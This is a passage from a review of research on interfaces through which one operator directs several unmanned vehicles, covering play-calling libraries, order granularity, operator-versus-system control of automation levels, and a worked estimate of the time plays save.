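Later interfaces rely more on the map. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) describes IMPACT, a research control station from which one operator directs a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. To call a play, the operator selects an icon and a place, reviews the vehicle and route that the software recommends, and confirms. Each icon is a circle containing a symbol for the job: a plus sign for watching a point, a line for a road, or a square for an area. A mark on the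 edge of the circle shows the type of vehicle. Each play has its own colour on the map, shared by all its vehicles and routes. Routes are dashed while the play is being prepared and solid once it is under way, and a separate list shows the progress of every active play.

The arrangement of icons matters when a screen holds dozens of them. Air Force researchers borrowed an idea from video games, in which players pick quickly from large sets of icons, and tested it on a display of plays. They coloured the icons by type of play, by type of vehicle or not at all, and sorted them into rows by type of play, by type of vehicle or at random. Participants had to find and select the icon for a given play. Colour made no difference, but participants did best, and gave the highest ratings, when each row held the plays for one type of vehicle.

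That result is useful to designers, but it concerns finding the icon for a play the operator has already chosen. An operator who sees smoke behind the building has to choose the play first, and may not start by thinking about types of vehicle. *Mission-Coded Map Icon Decision Aids for Play-Based Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Autonomy Delegation* (Bartik, Ruff and colleagues, 2017) examines map icons coded by mission as an aid to that choice.

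A simpler aid is to shorten the menu. In a later version of IMPACT, the operator could right-click a place or vehicle to open a ring of icons showing only the plays that applied to it. Clicking on a boat, for example, brought up no plays for ground robots. Seven of the eight operators who tested this version used the ring, and it was the most common way of calling a play.

The same operators could also call plays by voice or by touching the screen, but only three of their 388 play calls were spoken and none used touch. This was largely because of the equipment. The speech recogniser got about 23% of words wrong even in phrases it was supposed to accept, and the touchscreen was so large that moving the mouse slightly was easier than reaching across it. Two operators also called a play by voice, forgot to confirm it and went on to call others. The unconfirmed calls took an average of 14 minutes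 to complete. An operator who forgets to confirm a play may well believe that a drone is on its way when it has not yet received an order. A conspicuous warning about unconfirmed plays might prevent this mistake, which better speech recognition would not fix.

### Writing and maintaining the library

Writing a play usually takes more than one kind of expert. Experienced operators know which jobs come up often and how they tend to go wrong, while engineers know what the vehicles and their control software can do. The IMPACT researchers studied how base-defence experts and vehicle operators thought through their work before designing the interface. Miller and colleagues say a playbook should contain tasks that any well-trained operator ought to know, so that the name alone conveys most of the meaning. But Shattuck's army officers disagreed about the meaning of "delay", so even a standard term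 needs a written definition and some training.

Miller and colleagues also want operators to be able to add plays, in a separate tool or mode from the one used to call them. They compare this to a basketball team, which calls plays on the court, discusses them during a time-out and works out new ones in the locker room between games. The operator could build a play from scratch or save a plan that had worked. Saving is quicker, but a saved plan contains values chosen for one occasion. Someone has to decide which of those values should become blanks to fill in, and which conditions the plan relied on that merely happened to hold. For example, a patrol that worked on a calm day may need a rule about wind before anyone else uses it.

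There is some evidence that people write better instructions when they can see what a planner will do with them. *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2024) describes a tablet system in which the user lays out a series of goals for a robot and a planner works out the actions. In a study with 32 participants, a preview of the resulting plan helped people write better programs. A play editor could offer the same kind of preview, but a play for several vehicles also involves dividing up the work and keeping the vehicles apart, which is harder to check by looking at one plan.

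Testing a play takes more than one successful flight, because the operator authorises every variation under the label. Tests of "Ground Attack" would need to cover at least the eight outlines. The testers would also want to try awkward values in the blanks, such as a very short road, a road through a no-fly zone, or a team of drones all low on fuel. Most of this can be done in simulation, but the results depend on how accurately the vehicles are simulated.

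Updates are riskier than they look because plays share subtasks. If an engineer adds a fourth way to suppress air defences, "Ground Attack" now covers 2 × 5 = 10 outlines, and every other play that includes the subtask changes too, although the names stay the same. An operator who learned "Ground Attack" last year could authorise an attack by a method they have never heard of. Whoever maintains the library therefore has to tell operators about changes to a play's parts as well as its name, and sometimes retrain them.

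If the library is too small, operators will often face situations that no play fits well. They then have to use the nearest play anyway or go back to placing waypoints. A bigger library covers more situations, but operators have more plays to learn and search through, and can more easily confuse similar ones. Pilots who tried voice commands in an earlier simulation worried about how much they would have to memorise if there were many plays. Between its two experiments, IMPACT went from 13 plays for six vehicles to 25 plays for twelve, and its speech system's vocabulary grew from 84 words to 322.

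Designers can keep the number of plays down by giving each one more blanks. A single "watch" play, with a blank that can hold a road, a building or an area, could replace three plays. The operator then has fewer names to remember but more to fill in on each call, and more chances to accept a suggested value that does not suit the job. Filtered menus like IMPACT's ring of icons make a large library quicker to search, but they do not reduce the testing it needs, and operators still have to learn what each play allows the software to do.

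## How detailed an order is and how many vehicles it covers

An operator who can give orders at any level of detail must decide each time how much of the job to spell out and how many vehicles the order should cover. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller calls these choices abstraction and aggregation. Together they set the granularity of an order.

An order's abstraction is how high it sits in the hierarchy of tasks. In Miller's example, a traveller can tell an assistant "Get me to LAX on Monday", or can name the booking site, ask for a non-stop flight and mention the car and the hotel. For drones, the lowest level is a single waypoint. Above it are subtasks, such as flying to a target, then plays, then superplays, which combine plays for several vehicles. For instance, "Secure the site" could be a superplay that assigns "watch building" to two drones and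 "watch road" to the other two.

Aggregation is how much equipment an order covers, from one vehicle to a group or the whole fleet. Miller also counts parts of a vehicle, so an operator could hand over control of a drone's camera but keep control of its flight. The right to use equipment can have its own level of authority. In one of his examples, a subordinate may use the company's drone freely but must ask before using the battalion's.

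### Four orders on a grid

Imagine a grid with abstraction going up the page and aggregation going across it. With two levels of each, the four drones watching the building and the road could receive these orders:

| | One drone | All four drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play or superplay | "Drone 2, watch the road until six." | "Everyone, secure the site until six." |
| Waypoint | "Drone 2, fly to the bridge." | "Everyone, fly to the car park." |

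Miller points out that abstraction and aggregation usually rise together, since a bigger task tends to involve more equipment, but they don't have to. A pilot who tells a single wingman to "Reconnoiter" gives a high-level order to one aircraft. An operator who sends every vehicle to the car park, perhaps because a helicopter is about to pass over the building, gives a low-level order to the whole fleet.

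Four drones ordered to the car park cannot all occupy the same point. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes a "Team-Move" command for ground robots that deals with this by treating the chosen point as the centre of the group. If the robots' average position is c and the operator picks the point g, a robot now at p heads for roughly p + (g − c). A drone 50 metres north of the group's centre would finish about 50 metres north of the car park. Each robot planned its own path rather than staying in formation, and in all but the simplest mazes the robots arrived from different directions. Drones moving like this would need some rule to keep their paths apart.

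An operator can give fewer orders if each one is less detailed or covers more vehicles. Planning every route for the four drones took the operator thirty-two waypoints. Eight would be enough if all four flew one route in formation, but a single formation cannot watch two doors and a road. Giving each drone its own play takes four orders, and a superplay takes one.

The playbooks Miller had built by 2005 let the operator give orders at any level of abstraction but had no separate setting for aggregation. Other researchers have used RoboFlag, a simulated robot game, to compare interfaces from different parts of the grid.

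### What the operator gives up with a broad order

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off among competence, workload and unpredictability. Competence is how reliably the right thing gets done across situations. Unpredictability is how hard it is for the operator to foresee exactly what the automation will do. For a given level of competence, an operator can reduce workload only by leaving more to the automation, which makes its behaviour less predictable.

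An operator who calls the "Ground Attack" play without adding details, with two aircraft to choose from four, could get any of its 48 combinations. Naming the two aircraft leaves 8 combinations, then asking for a decoy leaves 2, and then saying whether to assemble on the way in leaves 1. Each choice takes a little time and rules out some outcomes that might surprise the operator.

The number of combinations is only a rough measure of unpredictability. An operator who has seen the planner pick the nearest aircraft every time can probably guess what it will do next, even with 48 options open. A detailed order can also produce a bad result, as it did with the drone that kept circling behind the removal van.

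According to Miller, the saving in workload also depends on whether the automation can competently plan and carry out the task at the level of the order. A more competent planner lets the operator give broader orders without worse results.

To cut the work of reviewing a plan, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026), in *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, apply levels of abstraction to the display. Their design, from the German Aerospace Center, is for a fighter pilot who manages several drones from the cockpit. Working with military pilots, they divided the description of a plan into five levels:

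1. The expected chance that the whole mission succeeds.
2. How well the plan meets the mission's objectives, and how risky it is.
3. Tasking, timing and use of resources, along with the separate risks to the pilot's aircraft, the drones and friendly forces, and the risk of a mishap.
4. Physical functions, such as flight performance.
5. Physical parts, such as the state of an engine.

The screen always shows the top three levels, and the pilot can click to see the rest. In one illustration, the current plan has a 40% chance of success. The next level down shows that the plan meets 60% of the objectives and carries a risk of 80%, and a red icon below that indicates that much of the risk is to the drones. When the planner offers alternatives, the screen shows the same figures for them side by side.

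This seems a sensible way to let a busy pilot read only as much as the situation requires. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated it with fighter pilots when they published the design. The design also relies on the planner's percentages. If a missile battery is missing from the planner's data, the pilot will see a reassuring number at the top and have little reason to look further down.

### The Air Force's multi-level interface

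The US Air Force Research Laboratory designed an interface for changing the level of detail in orders during a flight. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) wrote that the operator should have all the flexibility that a human supervisor has in instructing, redirecting and overriding well-trained subordinates, even though the software cannot understand ordinary speech as a person would. They called the concept FLEX-IT, short for "Flexible Levels of Execution – Interface Technologies".

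FLEX-IT has four control modes, ranging from the most detailed, in which the pilot flies one drone with a stick and throttle, to the least detailed, in which the pilot calls a play. In an intermediate mode called the "noodle", the stick and throttle draw the drone's future path instead of moving the drone directly. The path appears on the map as a bendable line extending from the drone's nose. The pilot can shape the next few minutes of flight this way and then attend to something else.

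The designers wanted pilots to be able to adjust what the automation was doing, take control, and hand it back without starting again. Suppose the "watch road" play is running when a truck turns onto a farm track. The operator could draw a noodle along the track for drone 1, fly it with the stick if the truck stops under some trees, and return it to the play once the truck has gone.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the tests of FLEX-IT. Nineteen drone operators looked at storyboards and a demonstration, and their ratings and comments suggested that the controls were intuitive and the changes between levels smooth. The team then extended the design to several drones. *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) describes sessions in which pilots and video gamers each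 used it in a laptop simulation for ninety minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers again called the results promising, but the participants' comments showed that the interface needed to be more flexible and easier to use. That is a substantial criticism, because flexibility was the whole purpose of the design. These sessions helped find faults, but they did not compare FLEX-IT with a simpler interface.

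In a smaller experiment, people could usually draw a complex noodle path in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun estimated that this reduced the attention required by about 90% for typical operations. At that rate, a path that takes ten minutes to fly by hand would take one minute to draw, leaving nine for the other drones. The drawing times were measured, but the flying times they were compared with were only estimated. The comparison also assumes that the operator can ignore the drone while it follows the line, which is not always wise when the drone is tracking a moving target such as a truck.

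Moving between levels of automation may itself hurt performance. Ruff and Calhoun also report experiments in which participants assigned new photography tasks to several simulated drones and then rerouted the drones accordingly. Each step had either a low or a high level of automation. Participants finished both steps faster, on average, when the levels matched than when they differed. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, participants also performed better on several tasks when the levels matched. The researchers attribute this to people losing track of which parts the automation is handling and acting on a wrong assumption.

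That is a warning for any interface with four control modes, but the participants did not choose the levels themselves. An operator who has just taken manual control of drone 1 is less likely to forget who is flying it, although after ten minutes attending to the other three drones, the risk may be about the same.

### Directing robots one at a time or as a group

Like Young and Kott, Goodrich and colleagues distinguish the playbook style from sequencing, in which the operator directs the robots one at a time. The two styles differ mainly in aggregation, which is the number of robots a single order covers.

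The sequencing style limits how many robots one operator can handle. If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 60, an operator can handle at most 60/20 + 1 = 4 before some have to wait. Better automation lengthens the time a robot can be left alone, but the operator still has to notice when it needs help. In a test by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people guided one simulated robot through a maze while doing sums at the side of the screen. They either steered the robot directly or gave it waypoints, and it occasionally got stuck. Without an alarm, people took significantly longer to notice a stopped robot when using waypoints than when steering. With a beep and a flashing icon, the difference disappeared. The delays were only seconds long, but the result suggests that an interface that takes less detailed orders also needs better alerts.

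Some operators change style when they run out of time. In another experiment, 23 people each guided three simulated robots to goals that kept appearing at random places. The researchers' model for predicting how long this would take assumed that operators would serve the robots in turn. People did better than predicted when they steered two or three robots directly in the most complicated maze. They had spread the robots around the maze. When a new goal appeared, they sent the nearest robot, and they ignored goals that were far from every robot. Goodrich and colleagues call this "zone defense" and count it as a simple playbook style.

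It is weak evidence for plays, since the interface had none. Operators still steered each robot separately and changed only how they divided up the work. But it does suggest that operators under pressure think about the team as a whole, which an interface could support by letting them assign zones directly.

A third experiment included a true group order. Eleven people each directed three simulated robots trying to tag three opponents. Tagging an opponent required two robots to be close to it. At random moments the screen switched to Tetris, and the player could neither watch nor command the robots. The experiment had five setups with different kinds of automation, two of which offered the group order, called Team-Move.

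In one of those two, the robots stopped and waited when they reached their destination. Very few players used Team-Move in that setup, and those players' robots achieved little during the Tetris interruptions. In the other, the robots began searching or chasing by themselves on arrival, and more players used the command. Compared with a setup that had the same automatic behaviours but no group order, this one produced fewer sonar contacts with opponents while players were attending to the robots, but many more while they were playing Tetris. Players seem to have focused on planning while attending to the robots, which helped once they had to look away.

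With eleven players and five setups that differed in several ways at once, these results show only tendencies. They still suggest that sending a whole group to a waypoint is of little use to a busy operator unless the vehicles have something sensible to do when they arrive, since the order specifies only a destination.

The fourth experiment concerned how an operator should adjust a group plan. Thirty people planned missions in which three robots had to cross dangerous ground and reach three places at the same time or in a set order. Each person used four displays, with two levels of maze complexity and three kinds of constraint, making 24 combinations. One display was a map on which the person could change a robot's path, and the software changed the other robots' paths to keep the timing right. The other three left out the paths. One listed possible arrival times, another graphed the exposure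 to danger for each arrival time, and the last had bars the person could drag, showing each robot's exposure and the team's total.

When people used the map, they reported a significantly higher workload on the NASA-TLX, clicked more, and chose plans that exposed the robots to more danger. The map was quicker only when the mission had forbidden areas. Goodrich and colleagues conclude that someone directing a group of robots may do better to adjust the terms of the group's coordination, such as timing and cost, than to adjust the behaviour of one robot.

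This is a reason not to make waypoints the only way to modify a play. The operator could instead ask for less risk or an earlier arrival and let the planner redraw the routes. But the displays also differed in what they showed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of detailed control from that of seeing the costs. An operator with information the planner lacks, such as which field is flooded, will still need the map.

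### Team orders in a fighter cockpit

*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021), from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, studies fighter missions in which one crewed aircraft leads three to five drones and the pilot chooses how many of them each order covers. A pilot who gives each drone its own task also does most of the coordination. In earlier work from the same institute, the pilot gave the whole team a single complex task, and software on each drone negotiated who did what. That design left pilots less aware of the situation and less in control, and encouraged complacency.

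In the 2021 design, the pilot gives a planning program a task for one drone or for the team, and the program works out the individual tasks and their timing. Heilemann and colleagues call these options "scalable delegation levels" and tested them in a fast-jet simulator with experienced German Air Force pilots. Team orders were faster and less prone to error, but in some situations the pilots needed to command drones individually.

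This is consistent with the case for a flexible interface, and the participants were pilots, the kind of people who would use one. They also reported very high trust in the drones, but high trust can be a symptom of complacency, which the institute's earlier design had produced.

### Mixed granularity with real robots

*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) used eight real robots and a tablet app that overlays virtual objects on the camera picture. When an operator drags the virtual copy of an object to a new place, a team of robots pushes the real one there. The operator can also move a single robot, or draw around several and move them as a group. If someone moves one robot out of a team that is pushing an object, the others stop until it reaches its new position. This rule is reasonable for pushing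 boxes but would not suit "watch building", where the remaining drones should carry on.

Twenty-eight students worked in pairs to move two objects across a room and then set them precisely in place. Each pair did the task once in each of two conditions, in random order. In the mixed condition, both people could use every control and divide the work as they liked. In the single-granularity condition, one person handled the transport and could only move objects, while the other handled the placement and could only move robots.

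The median time was 7.93 minutes with mixed control and 10.63 minutes without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Patel and Pinciroli's test statistic corresponds to a 10–4 split among the 14 pairs, presumably in favour of mixed control. Fourteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time. Twenty-five of the 28 students preferred the mixed condition.

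Mixed control also spread the work more evenly. With fixed roles, the person placing the objects used the app significantly more than the person transporting them, who tended to get distracted. With mixed control, the difference was not significant. Most of the transport operators found mixed control more mentally demanding. Patel and Pinciroli regard this as an improvement because it kept the operators involved, but it might not be one for a soldier who also has other work to do.

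The experiment simultaneously changed the controls each person had and their freedom to divide up the work. In the mixed condition, people still preferred to move objects during transport and robots during placement, as the fixed roles required. Patel and Pinciroli conclude that the forced roles were the only significant difference between the conditions. The students' preference may therefore have come from being able to help each other.

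Patel (2020), in *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, reports a larger programme of eight user studies with 122 participants. It concludes that mixed granularity, better information about the robots, and communication between operators all improve operators' performance. Because the studies cover all three factors, there is less evidence on granularity than the total of 122 participants suggests. A cleaner test would let each pair of operators divide the work freely in every condition and vary only whether they can command objects alone, robots alone, or both.

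## Whether the operator or the system should change the level of automation

When the truck turns off the road, the operator with four drones starts steering drone 1 after it and has little attention left for the pictures of the two doors, which still need checking for people going in and out. If the control station has recognition software that can do this, the operator could switch it on, or the station could switch it on automatically when it detects that the operator has fallen behind.

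Researchers call automation adaptable if the operator changes its level and adaptive if the system does. The software can be identical in both cases. A playbook is adaptable because the operator decides when to call a play and when to take back control of a drone.

### What can trigger a change

An adaptive system needs some sign that it is time to step in. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, list four kinds of trigger, which designers can also combine:

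- Mission events. The recogniser comes on whenever a vehicle leaves the road. Designers can fit such rules to the tactics beforehand, but the rules cover only events that somebody foresaw, and they ignore how well the operator is coping.
- Measured performance. The recogniser comes on when the operator has missed, say, half of the recent changes on the map. This responds to the individual, but the system may need anything from tens of seconds to many minutes to gather the evidence.
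- Physiological signs, such as heart rate or pupil size. These can show a change sooner, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that the sensors would work in rough field conditions.
- A model of the operator. The recogniser comes on twenty minutes into the mission because the model predicts that people will be struggling by then. This treats all operators alike.

Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) classify these triggers separately from the changes that an adaptive system makes. The distinction is useful because a mistaken trigger does little harm if the system only removes clutter from the map, but could do a lot of harm if the system takes over a drone.

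### The case for leaving the change to the operator

The operator often has information that the system lacks. For example, an operator who expects a particular visitor at the north door may want to watch that door in person even when busy, and measuring the operator's workload would not reveal this.

For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) asked nine pilots of medium and large drones to describe an occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight. Three had been dealing with a fault that the system had not yet reported, and three others had been avoiding bad weather. The interviews covered only interventions, so they cannot show how often pilots step in wrongly or too late. They do show that a system that waits for its own sensors to detect a problem would sometimes respond later than its pilot.

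An operator who has just switched on the recogniser is also at least reminded that it is on. This matters because people in the Air Force experiments on matched and mixed levels of automation seemed to lose track of which parts of the job the software was handling.

Letting the operator make the change also avoids surprises. Each of Grindley's pilots described a second occasion, when the system had started the intervention or prompted one, usually after a sensor or a generator failed. The pilots spent a larger share of these accounts on working out what was wrong. That is partly because the events were failures, but an operator who finds the recogniser unexpectedly running has a milder version of the same problem. It may have come on because the operator was missing things, because the truck moved, or because of a fault.

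The main objection to having the operator change the level of automation is that delegating takes work. The operator has to notice the overload, decide which task to hand over, find the control and check that the software has started, while the truck is driving away. A busy operator may well carry on as before, because reorganising the work takes time now and saves it only later. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a choice between the extra workload of adaptable automation and the extra unpredictability of adaptive automation. They knew of some early evidence that operators benefit from delegating tasks to several vehicles, but doubted whether anyone had shown that the benefit would persist under high workload and stress.

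Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it showed more of how it worked, but that letting them choose how much to see brought no improvement over a fixed setting. This is only indirect evidence that operators may not benefit from choosing the level of automation, because the study concerned what a display shows rather than who does a task.

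### The case for letting the system decide

An adaptive system can help an overloaded operator without waiting to be asked. In 1988, Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation, used the word "clumsy" for automation that adds work when people are already busy and helps when they do not need it. A typical case is a crew having to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes before landing because air traffic control has changed the runway.

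Better-timed automation can reduce workload even if the operator gets less of it overall. Hilburn and colleagues tested this in 1997 with military air traffic controllers using software that calculated aircraft descent paths. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, heart and pupil measurements indicated a lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on.

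Charles Billings and David Woods warned in 1994 that users may be unable to predict what a truly adaptive system will do. Automation can already make operators less aware of what is happening in the task. If it also switches itself on and off, they have to monitor the automation as well as the mission, so a system meant to reduce workload could increase it. Parasuraman and colleagues reply that several simulator studies found no such loss of awareness, but concede that this may not hold in practice.

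The problem is more serious when the operator cannot predict the trigger. An operator who knows that the recogniser comes on when a vehicle leaves the road can anticipate the change, but nobody can predict when their own heart rate will cross the threshold that triggers one.

### Experiments with adaptive automation

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which each participant supervised a simulated drone and a ground robot on a reconnaissance mission. Participants identified targets in the drone's pictures, rerouted the robot when an obstacle blocked it, answered radio messages, and watched a map for icons that changed. In one condition they did all the tasks themselves. In another, target-recognition software took over identification at a set point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the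 icon changes. The experimenters ran each condition with an easier and a harder radio task.

The conditions did not differ significantly before the software could turn on. Afterwards, participants noticed the most icon changes with adaptive automation, fewer with fixed automation, and the fewest with none. Their answers to questions about enemy threats followed the same pattern. They also rated their workload lower with either kind of automation than with none.

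Adaptive automation beat fixed automation even though it helped only people who were doing badly, but the article does not give the number of participants. No condition let participants switch the software on themselves, so the experiment supports adaptive over fixed automation but does not test adaptable automation. Performance on the icon task also both triggered the automation and served as one of the main measures of success. In the field, the task would be one more job for a busy soldier, as Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge, unless designers could measure performance on something the soldier already does.

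The Air Force Research Laboratory studied performance triggers in more detail, using a simulator in which one person supervises several drones. Ruff and Calhoun describe a scheme that tracked five types of task and adjusted the automation of one, image analysis. Participants performed better at image analysis and at other tasks with this scheme than with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred it.

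However, the scheme raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. People did well with a lot of help, which made it hard for the system to judge when to withdraw it. They therefore tended to stay at a high level, where complacency is more likely. The researchers changed the thresholds so that the level would drop more easily. Participants still analysed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

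The changes themselves may have kept people alert, whatever prompted them. To test this, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, divided 24 participants into two groups. The level of automation depended on performance in one group, while in the other it changed at set intervals, about as often as in an earlier adaptive experiment. The groups did not differ significantly in performance.

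This result is worrying for performance triggers but not decisive, because an experiment with twelve people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, and would miss most smaller ones. The level also changed significantly more often in the performance group. Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up that pairs the participants, so that each person on the timer gets exactly the changes that a partner's performance produced. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether measuring performance has any benefit over using a timer.

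### Direct comparisons

In 2012, Kidwell, Calhoun, Ruff and Parasuraman compared adaptable and adaptive automation in the same simulator, with every participant trying both. In the adaptive trials, performance determined the level of automation for image analysis. In the adaptable trials, participants could change the level at any time through a window on the screen.

When participants set the level of automation themselves, they did slightly better on a separate task of noticing changes but took slightly longer on average to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating kept people alert to unexpected events, and that managing the level took up some of their time. The results roughly match what each side of the debate predicted. Ruff and Calhoun's summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the differences, so we can't tell from it which effect matters more.

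The participants' choices were strongly related to personality. Highly extraverted people chose the highest level, management by exception, and less extraverted people chose management by consent. If operators choose a level by temperament and then leave it alone, the level will seldom change to suit new circumstances, such as the truck turning off the road.

*Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) reviews experiments by Sauer and colleagues on stress and automation, which used simulated process control rather than drones. Under high stress, people who controlled the automation themselves worked more actively and felt more confident than people with purely adaptive automation. When the automation adapted to their performance, people sometimes felt more burdened, tired and anxious than when it adapted to events or when they controlled it themselves. Johnson suggests that operators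 may worry about "being taken over" when they falter. In a low-stress setting, no arrangement had a clear advantage on the main task. These findings suggest that people under pressure are not always better off when the system decides for them.

Johnson also pooled 35 studies from 2000 to 2025. Compared with fixed automation or manual control, changeable automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and reduced workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). But Johnson counted a study as "adaptive" whether the system or the user made the changes, so the averages support changeable automation but are little evidence about who should change it. Johnson also reports that triggers based on the operator's state worked best and triggers based on performance worst, but gives no separate figures for them.

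### Dividing the work by role

Another approach is to agree beforehand who does what. Elizabeth Frost, Jessica Bartik and colleagues built a task display for IMPACT, the base-defence control station, to help an operator share work with a teammate, either a person or software, that had its own vehicles. The display listed tasks by priority and showed who was responsible for each, and teammates could use it to trade parts of a task.

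Frost then tested two ways of organising such a team, in which the operator either supervised the teammate or divided the work with them by role. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle Tasks* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) reports that twelve participants had a human teammate and twelve had an automated one. Each participant completed four 30-minute trials, working in both ways on a simpler and a more complex mission.

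Teams did better on every measure, and workload was lower, when they worked by role. Performance did not differ between human and automated teammates, though participants communicated more with the human ones and rated them higher for trust and reliability. With only twelve people in each group, the lack of a difference in performance doesn't show that the two kinds of teammate were equally good.

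The result suggests that an operator can avoid some of the work of delegating by dividing the tasks in advance. But the study compared supervision with teamwork, not adaptable with adaptive automation, and roles chosen for a planned mission may not work when a truck does something unexpected. Even with the display, participants wanted a quicker way to see who had which task. Frost and colleagues responded by sorting the tasks into columns, with the operator's own tasks in one and shared tasks in another.

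### Reading the operator's condition

Better sensors have revived interest in physiological triggers, but even an accurate reading may not show how the automation should respond. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a conceptual paper from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl (2026) points out that the same signals may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a loose sensor. Using several sensors does not necessarily help, because one disturbance can affect them all and make them appear to agree. A system that keeps updating its baseline for the operator may also come to treat growing fatigue as normal.

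Even when the system correctly predicts that the operator will struggle, stepping in may not help. In one comparison that Vogl cites, tasks moved between person and machine more often when heart rate triggered the change than when performance did, and the benefits varied by task. Each intervention also changes the signals the system measures next. If the operator's pulse slows after the recogniser comes on, the operator may have recovered or may have less to do.

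Vogl proposes that a system should pass a separate test at each step from raw signal to action. In a hypothetical example, a pilot's body shows signs of effort during a landing approach, but the pilot is flying accurately and answering the radio promptly, so the system does nothing. If the pilot's gaze narrows, the replies slow and the aircraft begins to drift, the system may offer limited, reversible help without taking the controls. This caution is sensible, but Vogl presents no experiment showing that such a system would perform better than a simpler one.

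### When the system proposes and the operator decides

In mixed schemes, the system can suggest a change, but the operator makes the final decision. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended starting with these schemes, using either management by consent or management by exception for the change, but would let the system carry out some urgent safety responses without permission.

Software for this already exists in the laboratory. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes a test in which people do several cockpit-like tasks at once. The program tracks performance on each task. If performance falls below a threshold, a flashing light prompts the operator to turn on automation for that task with one click. *Best of Both Worlds Design and Evaluation of an Adaptive Delegation Interface* (de Visser, Kidwell and colleagues, 2013) describes an "Adaptive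 Interface Management System" that combines delegation with adaptation for drone operators.

With a proposal, the operator doesn't have to notice the overload or work out which task to hand over. It also removes most of the surprise, because nothing changes until the operator answers. But an operator who is busy chasing the truck may miss the flashing light and get no help. Under management by exception, that operator would still get help, but one who misses the announcement will be just as surprised as with a fully adaptive system.

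The operator may also accept a bad proposal. Rovira and colleagues tested this with a simulated battle in which participants chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to send. An automated aid gave correct recommendations 80% or 60% of the time. Participants decided more accurately when the aid was right, but their accuracy fell sharply when it was wrong, especially with the 80% aid, presumably because they had learned to trust it. Accuracy did not fall this way when the aid only listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances and left the judgement to the participant.

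That experiment was about choosing targets, but it suggests a way to word proposals. A message such as "you have missed four of the last six people at the north door" gives the operator evidence to judge, whereas "turn on recognition?" mainly prompts the operator to agree. The longer message takes more time to consider, though, and the operator is already short of time.

Operators can avoid some of this by setting the rules before the mission, as they could with the Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental helicopter aid. The drone operator could decide at noon that the recogniser should take over the doors whenever a vehicle leaves the road. The operator then makes the decision at a quiet time and, if they remember the rule, isn't surprised by the change. This seems the most promising compromise for foreseeable events. Unforeseen ones still need a proposal or a decision on the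 spot, and whether the system asks or announces can depend on how serious a mistake would be. The system could announce that it is turning on a recogniser and go ahead, because that is easy to undo, but it should ask before moving a drone away from a door, which is harder to reverse.

None of these experiments tested a mixed scheme against both adaptable and adaptive automation on the same mission, so the case for mixed schemes rests mostly on reasoning.

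## Whether plays reduce the operator's workload

Delegating a task is worthwhile only if it leaves the operator with less to do. Calling a play takes time, the plan may need correcting, and someone still has to watch the vehicles carry it out.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Leaving monitoring aside for the moment, a play saves effort when

c + p × r < n × w.

Here c is the time the operator needs to call the play and check the plan, p is the chance that the plan needs a repair, and r is the time a repair takes. Without the play, the operator would have to place n waypoints, each taking time w.

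Suppose an operator wants eight drones to search a stretch of coast, each along a route of six waypoints. Entering the 48 waypoints at 3 seconds each takes 144 seconds. Calling a "search coast" play and checking the plan takes 30 seconds. If one plan in five needs a two-minute repair, repairs add an average of 0.2 × 120 = 24 seconds. The play then takes 54 seconds on average, 90 seconds less than entering the waypoints individually.

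The play saves less time with fewer drones. If it took 54 seconds whatever the size of the team, it would save no time with three drones, whose eighteen waypoints also take 54 seconds to place. With one drone, placing the six waypoints would be faster. With eight drones, the play is faster on average unless more than 95% of plans need a repair. If a repair took five minutes instead of two, that limit would fall to 38%.

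Some plays also take longer than the average. When the plan needs a repair, the play takes 150 seconds of the operator's time, slightly more than the waypoints would have. The repair may well come when the operator is already busy, because whatever upset the plan, such as a ship in the search area, probably needs attention too.

Suppose the search lasts half an hour and the operator checks each drone every five minutes, which makes 48 checks in total. An operator who drew the routes knows where each drone should be and needs 2 seconds per check. An operator who let the software choose the routes needs 4 seconds, because they must work out what the drone is trying to do before they can judge whether it is doing it properly.

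| | Waypoints | Play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving the order | 144 s | 30 s |
| Repairs, on average | none assumed | 24 s |
| Total before monitoring | 144 s | 54 s |
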